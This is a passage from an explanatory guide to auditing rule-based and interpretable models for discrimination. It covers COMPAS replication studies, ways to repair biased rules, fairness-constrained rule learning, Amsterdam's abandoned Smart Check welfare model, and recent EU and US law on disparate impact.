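Rudin and colleagues then removed the estimated effect of age and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. For the most accurate kind, the typical error was 0.506 points with race and 0.520 without. The other three were also only slightly less accurate without race.

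The researchers suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. However, their models left much of the score unexplained, and much of what COMPAS uses is missing from the public data. They could reconstruct only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the parts of the score they studied. They had all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One question asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. The answer could be a proxy for race, but rules extracted from the public data could not reveal that.

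Rudin and colleagues also mention an analysis by Fisher and others, who searched all the models that imitate COMPAS well for the ones that depend on race most and least. That range is more informative than any single imitation, although the analysis lacks the same columns. To find out what COMPAS itself does, an auditor would need to submit complete questionnaires to it and change the answers one at a time.

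When many rule sets fit about equally well, an audited party could choose the most flattering one, so the auditor should extract the rules.

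## From a finding to a decision about deployment

If an auditor confirms that a rule burdens a protected group, the organisation may keep the rule only if it can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim that no less harmful method would achieve. Otherwise, it can edit the model, change the training data, train a different model or abandon the project. Any repair can fail or move the burden to other people, so the auditor has to measure the effects again.

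### Deleting a rule or a feature

If an auditor deletes a rule from an ordered list, the rules below it decide the cases it used to decide. The invented lender with ten applicants could use this list: refuse anyone without a credit history, grant anyone with a high income, refuse anyone in the south, and grant everyone else. An auditor might want to delete the rule about the south because district is a proxy for the minority.

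| Rule deleted | Minority granted | Majority granted | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.67 |
| South | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| No credit history | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.25 |

Deleting the rule that looks less reasonable worsens the ratio of minority to majority approval rates, because the only applicant it refused belongs to the majority. The rule about credit history causes the minority's disadvantage. Deleting that rule would help, but the lender has few records to show whether people without a credit history repay.

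Deleting a line from surrogate rules changes nothing for applicants, since the opaque model still makes the decisions.

Dropping a feature and retraining is more thorough, but the new model can use proxies for that feature instead, as the extracted rules did when Sabbatini and Calegari excluded sex as a feature.

### Correcting or reweighting the records

An organisation can also correct the past decisions before a model learns from them, but it has to know which decisions were wrong. The lender treated applicant 4 differently from applicants 9 and 10, who differed from applicant 4 only in their group, and the records don't show whether it should have granted all three loans or none.

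Reweighting avoids that question by making some records count more than others. Suppose a lender granted loans to 60 of 100 majority applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants. If decisions were unrelated to group, there would be 50 grants in each. A common method divides this expected number by the actual one:

| | Weight of each grant | Weight of each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |
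| Minority | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |

With these weights, both groups have a grant rate of 50%, and a program is less likely to learn rules that use group membership or its proxies. But the method treats the whole original gap in grant rates as an error, so the weights overcorrect if part of that gap had a legitimate cause. They also balance only the groups that someone thought to list.

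### Learning the rules again under a fairness constraint

A third approach is to make fairness a condition of the learning itself. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, present a program that looks for the most accurate set of rules within two limits. One limits the length of the set, counting each rule as one plus its number of conditions. The other limits the gap between two groups. When the program predicts reoffending, for example, the gap can be the difference in false negative rates, which are the shares of actual reoffenders whom the rules miss:

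| false negative rate of group 1 − false negative rate of group 2 | ≤ ε

The user chooses ε. A stricter version, equalised odds, also limits the gap in the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the rules wrongly flag.

There are far too many possible rules to compare every set, so the program uses column generation, which creates rules only when they are likely to help:

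1. It starts with a few rules or none.
2. It solves an easier version of the problem, in which a set can contain a fraction of a rule. The solution puts a price on each reoffender, which is roughly how much a new rule would gain by covering that person.
3. It searches for a new rule whose gain exceeds its cost. Without the fairness limit, the net cost is the number of non-reoffenders the rule covers, minus the prices of the reoffenders it covers, plus a charge for length.
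4. It adds any rule with a negative net cost and repeats the process until it finds no more or runs out of time.
5. It picks the best set of whole rules from those it has generated.

Lawless and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS data, measured on people the program had not seen:

| | No fairness limit | Equalised odds, limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.2% | 65.1% |
| Gap in false negative rates | 20 points | 1 point |
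| Gap in false positive rates | 22 points | 3.4 points |

The program removed most of both gaps but lowered accuracy by about two points. Across three datasets, it was more accurate than three rival methods whenever the limit was below 2.5 points.

However, these are the fairer rules. Both require a "score factor", which appears to record whether COMPAS had rated the defendant above low risk:

- If not Black, under 45 and score factor, then predict reoffending.
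- If Black, male, under 45, score factor and charged with a misdemeanour, then predict reoffending.

The rules with a fairness limit can flag a Black man charged with a misdemeanour (a minor offence) but not one charged with a felony. They can't flag any Black woman, so they miss every Black woman who reoffended. The researchers noticed that Black women are never flagged and say this is true of both sets of rules, but the set without a fairness limit contains a rule that can flag them. They suggest treating Black men, Black women, white men and white women as four separate groups. Black women who reoffended made up only 3% of the data, so the rates for that group would be less certain.

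The gaps in the table look small, but an auditor has to read the rules to see how the program achieved them. The rules also treat people differently by race, which is direct discrimination even though they are meant to reduce a disparity.

A small gap can also come from a useless model. A set of rules that flags nobody has the same false negative rate, 100%, in every group. On a credit dataset, two of the rival methods had no gap because they predicted the same outcome for everyone, and they were still 77.9% accurate.

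*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that can handle larger datasets and more than two groups. It gives each rule a weight instead of either including or excluding it, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The paper reports a good compromise between fairness, readability and accuracy. But predictions come from a weighted vote of the rules, so an auditor can't tell from a single rule what will happen to the people it covers.

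### Choosing a less discriminatory model

An organisation may not need a special learning method if several ordinary models perform about equally well. It can calculate how each model affects protected groups and choose the model with the smallest gap between groups. Programs that list near-optimal rule sets make this search easier.

Of the lender's three tied decision trees, the one that ignores group has a disparate impact ratio of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the two that use it. It is fairer, but it gets one more past decision wrong, the loan to applicant 4, the majority applicant who was approved without a credit history. The discriminatory trees are more accurate only because they copy the loan officers' discrimination. If the records contain biased decisions, requiring similar accuracy can rule out the fairest models.

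Searching many models also favours those whose gap is small by luck. The organisation should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on records it didn't use in the search.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to repair a readable model before using it to decide which welfare applicants to investigate. A caseworker normally reviews each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to make the first selection in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated.

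Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model, Smart Check, using code and group totals from the city. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the type of model whose curves revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. It calculated a risk score from 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. None of the features named a protected group, and the city avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

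The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. The labels marked more than half of the cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

Whether the first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
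| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure, called the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the last measure as too focused on efficiency.

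That choice affected the other measures, because the second row is the first multiplied by the fourth (for non-Dutch applicants, 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177). A model that flags one group more often can equalise the second row only if a smaller share of its flags on that group are wrong. The figures also imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as worth investigating. Because these rates differ, the two groups can't match on the first, third and fourth rows at once unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Nobody knows how much of the difference in labelling came from the investigators' own bias.

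The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, men were 14% more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

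To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse for the other cases. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew substantially, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children.

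Some people objected to the whole project. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but still wanted the project to stop. The council argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of women with a migration background.

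### The pilot and its result

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its original bias. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

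Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the real applications did. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The city had set the weights to offset a gap in old investigations, and the weights may have overcorrected if the gap was smaller among new applicants.

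Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 points, so chance could explain it. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.2-point gap, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times as many as it had.

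The city had tested Smart Check more carefully than most organisations do and could read every curve in the model, but it did not foresee what happened in the pilot. A test on past data can show that a model is unfit for use, but a good result applies only to people like those in the data, with outcomes labelled in the same way. It would have been safer to score new applications next without acting on the scores, and to have staff check a random sample of all applicants, including those the model did not flag.

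Abandoning the model didn't make the process fair either. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

### What the law requires before use

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare, to look for, prevent and correct biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also document the system's general logic and its test results. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with such uses, and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August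 2030. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

One change that already applies is Article 4a of the amended Act, which lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers organisations that use these systems, as well as other AI systems. Organisations must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also can't let other parties access it, which could make it hard to share with an outside auditor. The article allows the newly included organisations to check for bias but does not require them to.

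Since July 2023, as Lighthouse Reports notes, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit before they screen people with AI. Under Local Law 144 and the rules the city adopted that year, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor tests outcomes by comparing selection rates or scores by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, and the auditor doesn't have to read the rules the tool has learned.

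The US federal government is moving away from liability for disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act makes employers liable for hiring practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, unless the practices are job-related and necessary for the business. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. Its opinion also rejects the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race.

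The opinion didn't repeal the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion lacks the force of law, and SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* adds that private plaintiffs can still sue. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's schedule projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. It also reports that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

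The opinion would also make it harder to argue for a less discriminatory model. As Ogletree Deakins explains, it would require plaintiffs to identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer, including in cost. A rejected applicant who can't see the model would struggle to do that, and an employer could argue that even a two-point loss of accuracy makes an alternative less effective.

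For lending, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that removed disparate impact from the federal consumer finance regulator's equal credit regulation on 21 July 2026. National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions a lawsuit to overturn the rule. When the regulator issued it, lenders could still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

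None of these laws requires anyone to read a model's rules. The EU's documentation duties come closest, but they don't specify how to look for bias. Reading the rules can still matter legally, because a rule that names a protected group is evidence of direct discrimination even where the law disregards outcome figures.

### What an audit record should contain

A good audit record lets someone else repeat the audit and understand the decision that followed. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, published in the Dutch government's algorithm register, provides part of such a record. It lists the data sources for the Smart Check model, the staff who would review each flag, and the impact assessments. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the existing process, and it omits the pilot results that contradicted this.

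A fuller record would include:

- the version of the model, and all its rules in order, including the default rule;
- for surrogate rules, the extraction settings, the fidelity for each group and the number of disagreements in each direction;
- where the training records came from, who decided the outcomes, which outcomes are missing and how the auditor identified each person's group;
- how many people in each group each rule decides, and each group's overall rate of favourable outcomes;
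- how many rules the auditor searched, with what minimum support, and which suspicions the auditor wrote down beforehand;
- the chosen fairness measure, who chose it and why, and the results by the measures they rejected;
- for each finding, its likely cause, any justification the organisation offered, what it decided and who was responsible;
- for each repair, the results before and after on new records, including for groups it was not meant to help;
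- for a pilot, the number of cases needed, the results that would stop it, the same figures for the existing process and what actually happened;
- the changes that would require a new audit, such as retraining, a different threshold or a different population of applicants.
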